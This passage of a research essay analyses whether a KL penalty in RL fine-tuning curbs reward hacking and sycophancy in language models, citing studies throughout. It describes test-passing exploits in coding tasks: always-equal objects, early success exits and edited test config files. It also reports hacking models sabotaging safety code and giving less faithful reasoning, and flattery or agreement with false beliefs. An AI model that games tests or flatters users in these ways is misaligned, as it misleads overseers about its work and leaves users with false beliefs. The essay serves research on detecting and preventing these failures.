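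A commenter in a separate thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suggested that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain a model's longer-term plans. The silent teacher fits the second claim, since its policy was a plan for the whole conversation and the budget did not prevent it, but the text it produced was hardly natural.

Cohen and Hutter, who co-wrote the paper, have since defended imitation on its own in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity, including one based on the simplicity of optimal behavior. Their position is compatible with the theorem, even though the theorem relies on the same simplicity. Sampling from an imitator produces a one-in-a-million behavior about once in a million samples, whereas reinforcement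 learning searches for whichever of these behaviors earn high reward.

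## Coding models that force their tests to pass

Programming tasks are easy for this kind of search to exploit. A model writes a program, the training software runs it against a set of tests, and the model earns a reward if the tests pass. Developers want a program that works, but the proxy reward depends only on the test result, which a program can sometimes change without solving the problem.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, describe three ways to force tests to pass that worked in environments Anthropic used to train its Claude models. A program can return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with, exit with the code that signals success before any test has run, or add a configuration file that changes what the testing tool reports. Models that learned to use these exploits in the team's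 training then misbehaved in unrelated settings, for instance by sabotaging safety-related code.

### Why the exploit is easy to learn

An exploit takes a line or two, while an honest solution to a hard problem may take hundreds of tokens, and a mistake in any of them can fail the tests. The explanation, imports and function definitions around the exploit can stay the same, so the policy's probabilities for those tokens barely differ from the reference model's. Nearly all the divergence comes from the few tokens that begin the exploit.

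Training a model to force its tests to pass can require a larger KL divergence from the reference model than training it to solve the problems honestly. If the reference model uses an exploit once in 1,000 responses, making it certain takes at least 6.9 nats. If the same model solves a problem honestly in 2% of its attempts, making it solve that problem every time takes at least 3.9 nats. But the exploit's minimum is easier to reach. To solve every problem with only 3.9 nats, the network would have to raise the probability of exactly its correct attempts, which look different for each problem. An exploit that works on every problem requires one new behavior, which a network can learn without changing much else.

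*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes models that tried to force their tests to pass even on problems they could solve. The models trained on problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and could define their own tests in a response. In one training arm, they attempted this in 90% to 99% of responses at every level of difficulty. The share of responses counted as successful hacks was about 30 percentage points higher on the hardest third of problems than on the easiest, mainly because the honest part of the answer failed more often on the hard problems.

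### Training with and without the penalty

In *Preliminary investigation* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) trained open-weight models on programming problems with and without a KL penalty (β = 0.02), holding everything else constant. They chose problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time. The same three exploits as in Anthropic's environments worked on every problem. The researchers described the exploits in the system prompt and asked the model not to use them. Passing the tests earned 4 points whether or not the model used an exploit.

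The team ran three random seeds with Olmo-3-32b and one with Qwen-2.5-32b. Hacking emerged both with and without the penalty. The team reports the rates as training curves rather than final percentages, so the runs are better evidence that models learned to hack in both conditions than of the exact difference in rates. In an earlier replication of Anthropic's experiment, from March 2026, the same team compared the same two coefficients on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and described the hacking rates as similar. The penalty did change the models' written reasoning, which the reward left open, by making it a less faithful account of the hack.

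There were only four pairs of runs, all with the same three exploits, but one clear failure is enough to support the narrow claim that a penalty of this size does not reliably prevent hacking. In the earlier replication, which covered more models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models (OpenAI's open-weight series) each learned to hack with most of the coefficients tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02).

The KL calculation also conditions both models' probabilities on the prompt. A system prompt that describes an exploit can therefore make the exploit likelier under the reference model, which reduces the KL penalty the policy incurs for using it, even if the prompt also forbids it. In another part of the replication, the team left the descriptions out of the prompt and first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits. Without hints, the fine-tuned models then hacked very rarely,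 whereas the originals never did. Both Olmo models still learned to hack during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Those runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why the GPT-OSS models didn't learn to hack.

### The cost of hacking at β = 0.02

At β = 0.02, a divergence of 6.9 nats carries a penalty of 0.14 points. A policy that turns a one-in-1,000 exploit into a certainty therefore loses at least 0.14 points to the penalty and gains almost 4 in reward. If the reference model used the exploit only once in a million responses, the minimum penalty would be 0.28 points. The penalty would match the reward only at 200 nats, and a behavior that requires at least that much divergence would never turn up in training by chance.

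Many training programs rescale the rewards first. Under the original GRPO's scaling, if a share s of the responses to a prompt pass, the gap between passing and failing becomes 1/√(s(1−s)), which is never less than 2. With one success among 16 responses, the gap is 4.1, so the hack's advantage is still much larger than a penalty of 0.14. On problems as hard as these, most groups of responses contain no success, so training has nothing to reinforce in them until the first hack appears.

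Averaging over tokens can make the penalty much weaker, depending on where the software takes the average. If it subtracts the mean KL per token from the reward for a 500-token response, the penalty is 0.02/500, or 0.00004 points, per nat of total divergence, and about 0.0003 points for the one-in-1,000 exploit. In a GRPO-style loss, the software divides both the reward term and the penalty term by the number of tokens, so their ratio doesn't change and 0.14 is still the right figure to compare with the reward. Two developers who both report a β of 0.02 may therefore be using penalties that differ in strength by a factor of 500.

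UK AISI measured the penalty at about 2% to 3% of the total loss. The team cites work by Vassoyan and colleagues (2025) in which a KL term that contributed as little as 1% of the loss was still enough to bias a model and limit its exploration. A weak penalty can determine choices that do not affect the reward, but it has little influence on a choice worth 4 points of reward.

### Stronger penalties and direct ones

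The March replication team also tested a stronger penalty, training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model at coefficients of 0, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1 with several ways of describing the exploits. Hacking emerged faster at lower coefficients, and was most consistent when low coefficients were combined with detailed descriptions. These runs are weak evidence of how much a stronger penalty reduces honest performance, because the team had removed the easier problems and there was little honest performance to lose.

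Cohen and colleagues found with their simulated teacher that a KL penalty coefficient large enough to constrain the policy also kept it from learning. A similar problem arises for a coding model if the hack and the honest improvement require about the same KL divergence, because no coefficient will then block one and permit the other.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards from a program that checks the answer), points out that a KL penalty depends on the policy and the reference model but not on which accepted answers are correct. For example, the checker could accept the same two answers in two copies of a training run, with answer A correct and B an exploit in the first, and the reverse in the second. The penalty is identical in both, so it limits how far the policy moves but cannot steer it toward the right answer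 in each. The study acknowledges that the chance of a hack stays small when the reference model rarely hacks and the total divergence is small. A budget of hundredths of a nat gives this same guarantee for any behavior.

Penalizing the exploit itself avoids this difficulty if the software can detect it. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, one arm re-checked every passing response with a stronger verifier and gave it the reward that verifier assigned. The model still tried to define the tests in 2% to 43% of responses, depending on the seed. When the researchers lowered the reward for a failed audit, successful hacks disappeared in all three seeds and attempts fell to 0.12% or less. A hack can persist if it only gets no reward when caught, especially if it accompanies a correct solution, because the response then loses no reward.

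### How likely the hack was before training

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly where the exploit comes from. The researchers gave models an arithmetic game in two program files. One contains a list of numbers, a target, and a blank for an expression that uses each number once to reach the target. The other contains the test. A model can fill in the blank honestly, change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward depends on the test. The researchers also calculated a true reward, which training does not use, by checking the expression against the original numbers.

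The team first trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to hack. It then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before repeating the same reinforcement learning. The team had kept every example that passed the test, which is common practice, and about 1.2% of these were hacks that o4-mini produced when it could not find a solution. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Yet Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began exploiting the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and both had hack rates above 96% in the final evaluation.

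That change can occur with a modest KL divergence. If a fine-tuned model hacked in 1.2% of responses, as often as its examples did, raising the rate to 96.3% would take at least 4.1 nats. If it hacked once in 1,000 responses, which fits "nearly zero" better, the increase would take at least 6.5 nats. Both minimums are below a limit of 10 nats for the whole response.

When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the same training on Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried. Filtering the reference model's training data once therefore suppressed hacking, which a small KL coefficient could not have done, but the filter required a reliable way to identify the hacks. Subtracting reward for detected tampering during training kept hacking below 20% while honest performance continued to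 improve. Telling the model not to touch the tests also suppressed hacking, but the stricter of two such prompts drove honest performance to zero.

The examples also influenced which exploit the model used. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always hacked by rewriting the test. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to hack without examples always did so by changing the target instead. Both exploits earned the same reward, so each model's existing tendencies probably determined which one it used.

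Even with the contaminated examples, Llama3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, and two smaller models hacked in under 20% of cases. Factors other than a low initial rate of hacking also protect a model. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, using two small Qwen3 models and two loopholes, and recorded when each run first reached a step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. Some policies that hacked more before training took substantially longer to reach that point.

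Even with the same starting policy, the timing of hacking depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses sampled for each. Sampling more responses per problem made hacking start earlier, as did ordering the problems from easy to hard. Deng and colleagues did not vary the KL coefficient. They built a simulator that tracks how often the model gives correct, hacking and other responses to each problem, fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, and used it to predict runs of the larger one. It predicted the median onset of hacking with an average error of 11.3%. They also used it to choose a better problem order, which let them train 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

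Khalifa and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate had a clear effect when they held everything else constant. They fine-tuned three versions of each of three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The versions with more hacks in their data began exploiting the test earlier. For Llama-3.2-3B, all three versions ended at a hacking rate of about 80%, so the share of hacks affected only how quickly the model got there. For the other two models, the 5% version also ended with the lowest hacking rate. These results are consistent with those of *SimHack*, because the share of hacks can matter within one model and training recipe even when other differences outweigh it across models and recipes.

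### When training inherits hacks and when it amplifies them

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes hacking worse or only preserves the hacking the reference model already did. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied the question in a model small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every possible answer. They also show where the usual theory of the KL penalty stops describing real training.

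That theory favors the explanation that the model inherits its hacks from the reference model. At the penalized optimum, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. If a checker gives a correct answer and a wrong one the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities does not change. Hacks therefore make up the same share of the accepted answers to a prompt as they did under the reference model, whatever the value of β.

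Hacking can rise sharply even if the trained model inherits the reference model's share of hacks among accepted answers. Suppose a reference model answers correctly 4% of the time, hacks 1% of the time and fails otherwise, so hacks make up 20% of its accepted answers. With a very small β, the optimal policy gives accepted answers almost every time, and 20% of those are still hacks, so hacks make up about 20% of all its responses. This is a twentyfold increase in hacking at a KL divergence of about 3 nats from the reference model.

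The theorem also makes the UK AISI result more puzzling. On a problem that the reference model solves in 2% of attempts and hacks in 0.1%, the optimal policy would hack in under 5% of its responses and solve the problem honestly in the rest. The optimum would consist entirely of hacks only on problems that the reference model can never solve, though many of the problems may have been of that kind. Training also takes small steps on a network that uses the same parameters for every problem, and Li and colleagues show that such training need not reach the optimum.

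The task is single-digit multiplication. The 64 prompts are the pairs of numbers from 2 to 9, and an answer is any two-digit string from 00 to 99. For each prompt, the checker accepts the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. Versions of the experiment range from one where every prompt has its own wrong answer to one where all 64 prompts share the same one. The checker makes the same number of errors in every version, and only the number of prompts that share an error varies.

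The policy is a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained it on data in which 3% of the probability went to the accepted wrong answers. It then gave the right answer 44.1% of the time, and its hack share was 0.128. They define this share as the proportion of accepted probability that belongs to wrong answers, calculated for each prompt and then averaged. (Pooling all accepted answers before dividing gives a misleading figure, because it can rise even when no prompt's hack share changes. In this experiment it would rise by 0.057.)

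Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty nearly eliminated wrong answers that were accepted for only one prompt, but not a wrong answer that was accepted for every prompt. The average hack share over ten seeds was 0.025 ± 0.005 in the first case and 0.160 ± 0.050 in the second. Accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%, respectively.

The average of 0.160 is weak evidence of amplification on its own. Half of the ten seeds finished below the starting value of 0.128. Nine ended between 0.02 and 0.22, and the tenth ended at 0.56. Without that seed, the average would be about 0.11. The difference between narrow and shared errors is well supported, but whether a shared error grows beyond its original share depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table shows the average change in the hack share for runs with Adam, a standard optimizer.

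| Learning rate | Each prompt has its own wrong answer | All prompts share one | Seeds in which the shared error grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 10 of 10 |

For each run, Li and colleagues chose as the headline learning rate the smallest one that nearly maximized the checker's reward, a rule that a developer could apply without knowing the right answers. It usually selected 0.001. At 0.003 the reward was practically the same, but the shared error accounted for most of the accepted probability. A developer who watched only the reward could not have told these runs apart.

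The explanation lies in how a training step treats an answer. On each prompt, training raises the probability of an accepted answer in proportion to 1 − V, where V is the policy's pass rate, and lowers that of a rejected answer in proportion to V. In a network with shared parameters, changes learned on one prompt carry over to others. Suppose that a share u of the prompts accepts some wrong answer, and that the policy gives it the same probability on every prompt. The combined push on that answer is then proportional to

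u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

A wrong answer gains probability when the share of prompts that accept it exceeds the pass rate, and loses probability otherwise. Early in training, the pass rate is about 0.475, so an answer that a quarter of the prompts accept loses probability. Training never lowers the probability of an answer that every prompt accepts. As the pass rate rises toward 1, fewer wrong answers have an acceptance share above it, so training can make an error more likely at first and less likely later.

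The formula leaves out a lot. In the main experiment, the policy gave each wrong answer more probability on the prompts that accepted it, so the effective share was higher than u. Even when measured values replaced the formula's assumptions, the mechanism predicted the direction of the actual cross-prompt effect for 93% of the averages over conditions and training steps, but for only 70% of individual prompts. Other effects of sharing were about as large. Li and colleagues therefore use the threshold to describe one influence on the hack share, not to predict its final value.

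A control experiment supports the claim that sharing a network across prompts is responsible. Each prompt had its own copy of the same network, trained only on that prompt. With separate copies, the number of prompts that accepted a wrong answer made almost no difference to the hack share. For the error that all prompts accepted, the separate copies reduced the hack share by 0.090 and reached 95.9% accuracy.

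Under a strong KL penalty, the trained model again inherits the reference model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers, as the theory predicts, but this can lower accuracy. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, a β of 0.3 returned the hack share to its starting value and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The theorem explains most of that loss, because accuracy cannot exceed about 87% if an average of 12.8% of the accepted probability has to remain on wrong answers. Here the penalty prevented training from removing errors, but it would help where training amplifies them. The right strength therefore depends on whether the reference model's mix is better or worse than the one training would reach without the penalty, which a developer usually does not know in advance.

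*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) reports another case in which training departs from the theoretical optimum. Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. After each replacement, the policy can multiply its probabilities by the same reward factor again, so k rounds with a KL coefficient of β should end at the same policy as one round with β/k. In the paper's experiments, the learned reward roughly matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements than without them.

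Li and colleagues suggest that their result could explain why earlier studies disagree. They report that a preregistered comparison by Zhang (2026) found that models trained on leaky test suites mostly gave wrong programs that the original model had already produced. Each of those leaks let through wrong answers to one task. In *Countdown-Code*, rewriting the test works on every task, and hacking increased greatly. The three exploits in the UK AISI runs also work on every task. The explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the relevant overlap in any of these language models. Their own model gives two-token answers and learned its errors from planted examples, so it is very different from a model that writes programs.

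The team planted two wrong answers for each prompt, one shared by all prompts and one specific to that prompt, then compared two repairs to the checker. The first repair rejected the shared answer on every prompt, and the second rejected all the prompt-specific answers. Each removed 64 errors. Accuracy was higher after the first repair than after the second, by 38 points at a learning rate of 0.003 and by 8 points at 0.001. A developer with limited time to fix a test suite should start with the exploit that works everywhere, even if an audit counts it as only one of many faults.

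### Whether KL limits plans or only sentences

The LessWrong commenter who doubted that the penalty restrains a model's plans also said that a model reward hacking under it would write long, well-formed paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should cheat.

The commenter's claim that KL leaves plans alone is right in practice, though not literally true, because the penalty puts far more pressure on style than on a choice of strategy. The KL divergence of a whole response includes everything the response does, so a policy that follows a plan the reference model would rarely follow has to diverge from it somewhere. But that divergence can be much smaller than the divergence from a change in style. Unnatural wording that adds 0.1 nats at each of 500 tokens adds 50 nats in total. If the policy always decides to cheat and the reference model does so once in 1,000 responses, the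 decision adds only 6.9 nats, however much follows from it, provided that the later text is what the reference model would write after such a decision. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 1 point for the wording and 0.14 for the cheating.

The post that began the discussion was more hopeful. Its writer noticed that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score points and that language models seemed to do this less. One possible reason was that modern training methods limit how much the probabilities of actions change in each update. A model trained this way would be unlikely to try an extraordinary action unless something similar had already worked. The writer added that limiting changes in outcomes would be closer to what people want than limiting changes in actions.

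The six models that never hacked in *Countdown-Code* without contaminated examples give this view some support. They could have avoided hacking largely because they rarely or never sampled a hack, since training can reinforce only what the policy produces. The runs in *SimHack* averaged about 59,000 responses each. If an exploit's probability stays at one in a million, it has about a 6% chance of appearing even once in such a run. At one in 1,000, it would appear about 59 times. An exploit that is a thousand times rarer therefore takes about a thousand times as many responses to find, though contaminated examples, a description in the prompt or a much longer run can all make it likely to appear. Being a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats to the KL divergence of a policy that always uses the exploit. At β = 0.02, this increases the penalty by 0.14 points, while the hack's reward is 4.

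## Flattery selected by a reward model

Training can reinforce a test exploit only after the policy has produced one, but it can reinforce flattery immediately, because the models that developers start from already flatter their users. Flattery is one form of what researchers call *sycophancy*, which is telling users what they want to hear by praising them, endorsing their opinions or giving up a correct answer when they object. If the reference model often does this, a policy can become habitually sycophantic with a small KL divergence from it.

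### What a habitual compliment costs

Suppose the reference model opens 5% of its responses with a compliment such as "Great question!" and training raises that share to 90%. By the minimum-cost formula, the change takes

0.9 ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95) ≈ 2.4 nats.

That divergence arises once per response, in the opening tokens, so the minimum is 2.4 nats whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. Raising a behavior from one in 1,000 responses to the same 90% takes at least 5.9 nats.

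A reward model that only slightly favors compliments can raise their frequency from 5% to 90% if training uses its scores without rescaling them. That increase multiplies the odds of a compliment by 171, so at the penalized optimum a compliment has to add β ln 171 to the score, which is 0.51 points at β = 0.1 and 0.10 points at β = 0.02. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. On that scale, people would choose the complimentary version 63% of the time if it scored 0.51 points higher, and 53% of the time if it scored 0.10 points higher.

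A common habit also grows faster at the start. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and show that under weak optimization the rate of a behavior changes by approximately

q(1 − q) × (reward gap) / β,

where q is the reference rate and the reward gap is the average score of responses with the behavior minus the average score of those without it. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.0475 for the compliment and 0.001 for a one-in-1,000 behavior. With the same reward gap, the compliment therefore gains percentage points about 48 times as fast.

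The 5% is only an illustration, but measured rates of more serious sycophancy are far higher. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which usually produces the reference model for the next stage, the models gave up correct answers under pushback 51% to 61% of the time and sided with the user's stated opinions 80% to 92% of the time. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better-rated of two responses, then raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest of those increases, from 84.8% to 92.0% on opinions, needs a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats.

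Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can also increase flattery. During this stage, which came after preference training, OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, a larger increase than any that preference training produced. Even this increase requires a KL divergence of only about 0.06 nats.

### Whether reward models prefer flattery

The best controlled comparison comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of five stylistic biases. The team generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For each question, a language model rewrote a response to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote the result to remove the sycophancy. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in flattery. Three people judged each pair, and the team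 took the majority view.

People chose the flattering version about half the time. Three commercial language models, acting as judges, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Four reward models trained on a public collection of preference data chose it slightly less often than people did. With only 100 pairs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the language models clearly differed from people, but the reward models' small difference could be due to chance. The rewrites also mixed praise with agreement ("You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"), so the results don't show which of the two the judges favored.

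The trained reward models favored flattering answers about as often as people did overall, but they poorly predicted which flattering answers people would like. Their choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

Larger collections of human judgments show a mild preference for agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, then used the labels to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 points. People also favored truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded responses from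 three datasets on how much they validated the user. Most often, the two responses in a pair were equally agreeable. When they differed, people had chosen the more agreeable one 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third.

Preferences of this size are weak, but a small β magnifies them. Suppose a reward model learns a 56% preference for a behavior that appears in 5% of the reference model's responses. At the penalized optimum, the behavior appears in 37% of responses with β = 0.1 and in almost 100% with β = 0.02.

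That calculation assumes that people preferred the behavior itself. These datasets cannot establish this, because the two responses in a pair differ in many ways. Agreement was also often the right response. In the two datasets with the stronger preference, people favored validation by about 14 points when the user's factual claim was correct. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in one dataset, 3.4 in another and −2.3 in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the variation to who the annotators were and what instructions they received.

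The same team then tested whether training with a language-model judge can make a policy agree with users. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to favor sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once with that rubric and once with a rubric for the opposite value.

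After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the gap was still growing when training stopped. A shift of that size requires a KL divergence of only about 0.002 nats, so no practical KL limit would prevent it. However, the effect was small even though the team had selected these values to produce one. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

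### Best-of-n as a measuring instrument

Reinforcement learning mixes the effect of the reward model with the effects of the optimizer, the learning rate and the choice of prompts. Best-of-n sampling removes most of these other effects. It draws n responses from the reference model, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. The network's weights never change, and n alone sets the strength of the selection.

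It also comes with a simple limit on the KL divergence. Rank every possible response by its score, and let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than a given one. For a single random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n u^(n−1), which is therefore also the probability ratio between the two policies. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio:

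ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n.

For years researchers treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that u can take any value, but a likely response can appear several times among the n samples. In their example, a model produces one of two outputs with equal probability and the reward favors one of them. The true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 7.3 nats at n = 4,096 and keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact for long responses, each of which is very improbable, when n is moderate.

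If a reward model always scores responses with some behavior above those without it, the response selected by best-of-n shows the behavior whenever at least one of the n draws does. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the probability that a single draw shows the behavior.

| n | Upper limit on KL (nats) | Behavior that starts at 5% | Behavior that starts at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
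| 16 | 1.8 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 2.5 | 81% | 3.2% |
| 45 | 2.8 | 90% | 4.4% |
| 4,096 | 7.3 | nearly 100% | 98% |

At the modest values of n that are practical for developers, selection can make compliments routine, but exploits that were rare remain uncommon. These are the highest rates selection can reach, and a real reward model scores the rest of the response as well as the flattery.

### What selection did in practice

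Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and selected among them with the preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) used to train Claude 2. They measured three kinds of sycophancy. In feedback sycophancy, a model praises a text more if the user likes it. In answer sycophancy, its accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. In mimicry sycophancy, it analyzes a poem as the work of the wrong poet because the user misattributed it.

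Selection reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy, but feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Mimicry thus moved in opposite directions under the same preference model, so the outcome depends on the starting model and the optimization method as well as the scores. The 2.5 nats available at n = 32 allowed a large change in a common behavior but did not determine its direction.

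A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The team told the helpful-only model to agree convincingly with each one, drew 4,096 responses, and used the Claude 2 preference model to select the best. On the most difficult misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred the truth. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the 4,096 responses included a truthful one, but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher. Selecting the truthful responses could have corrected these cases with a KL divergence of at most 7.3 nats.

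In direct comparisons, the preference model scored the sycophantic responses above short factual corrections 95% of the time. This figure overstates the model's bias toward flattery, because the corrections gave no explanation and the team had chosen each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096. The model usually scored corrections that explained the error above the sycophantic responses, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic responses higher 45% of the time. People also generally preferred the truthful explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

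Shapira and colleagues later found out why selection can either increase or reduce sycophancy. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the team then ran best-of-n with a separate model, sycophancy rose with n on the questions where the scores favored agreement and fell on the others, so an average over all questions can hide two opposite trends.

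The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in warmth or confidence. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap could reflect style. The best-of-n result is less exposed to this problem, because the gap predicted the direction of change in responses written without those instructions.

### A compliment and a false belief

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic praise from sycophantic agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the user is right. Saying "Great question!" before a correct answer does little harm. Sycophantic agreement repeats a user's false claim, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and leaves the user with a false belief. The study counts an answer as sycophantic agreement only if the model answers correctly when the user expresses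 no view, which excludes errors caused by ignorance.

KL divergence does not measure which behavior is worse. Raising either one from 5% to 90% takes 2.4 nats, and the worse behavior can easily require less if the model already does it often. The fine-tuned models that Yang and colleagues tested already gave up correct answers in more than half of cases. Making them always give in would take only 0.5 to 0.7 nats, less than a third of the 2.4 nats needed to raise the compliment from 5% to 90%.

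The KL divergence needed to produce inappropriate agreement also varies with the user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found inappropriate agreement in 34% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Making agreement certain takes about 1.1 nats at the first rate and 2.0 at the second, so it takes less divergence with the users who most need a correction. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised the average rate by another 7 points. This increase involved no training, so a policy identical to the reference model would show it at a KL divergence of zero.

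### Penalizing the habit directly

Compliments this common are mostly easy to find and penalize. Anyone who reads 100 responses from a model that flatters 5% of the time has a 99% chance of seeing at least one example, whereas a one-in-a-million exploit would almost certainly escape notice. Software can recognize a stock opening and subtract points for it. The KL term hardly interferes, since removing a 5% habit altogether requires a divergence of only 0.05 nats.

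Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. If agreement always adds the same amount to the score, the penalty is that amount. Training with the penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the one training would otherwise produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference does. But the penalty only holds agreement at the reference rate, so a model that began by agreeing with false beliefs half the time would continue to do so. They did not test the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who lowered sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

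Detecting false agreement is harder than detecting a compliment because it requires knowing whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time, using labels that recorded in advance whether each claim was valid. Ordinary conversations have no such labels, and without them a penalty on agreement would also penalize every correct confirmation. Users also often imply their views without stating them. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

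Milder corrections have had modest effects. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the text that the preference model scored. The model then consistently chose less sycophantic responses, but on the misconceptions it still fell far short of the ideal selector. In the rubric experiment, rewarding the opposites of the 20 values lowered inappropriate agreement by only about 1 point relative to a neutral judge.

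Correcting a reward model for flattery can also go too far. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on extra pairs in which the flattering response was always the rejected one. Disagreement with people on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already chosen flattery slightly less often than people did, and the extra training widened that gap. The same method reduced disagreement by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness.

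## Harm confined to a small share of conversations

Any reasonable sample of responses will include habitual flattery but may miss a behavior confined to very few prompts. Such a behavior also barely changes the average KL divergence in a training log.

### How averaging over prompts hides a behavior

Suppose that on one prompt in 10,000 the policy always does something that the reference model does once in a million responses, and that the two models behave identically on every other prompt. The divergence is at least 13.8 nats on the affected prompts, but the average over all prompts rises by only 0.0014 nats. A developer who serves 100 million conversations with this mix of prompts would get about 10,000 cases of the behavior from the policy and most likely none from the reference model.

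Pinsker's inequality is too loose to rule out this increase. At 0.0014 nats, it allows a behavior's overall rate to change by up to 2.6 percentage points, and this behavior's rate rose by only 0.01 points.

A training log will usually not show even the 0.0014 nats, because a batch of 1,024 prompts contains 0.1 affected prompts on average, and about nine batches in ten contain none. One affected prompt raises its batch's mean by about 0.013 nats, which is easy to overlook in a run whose mean is several nats. Over 1,000 batches, however, training includes about 100 affected prompts, and a developer who kept a running list of the individual prompts with the highest divergence would have a fair chance of finding them.

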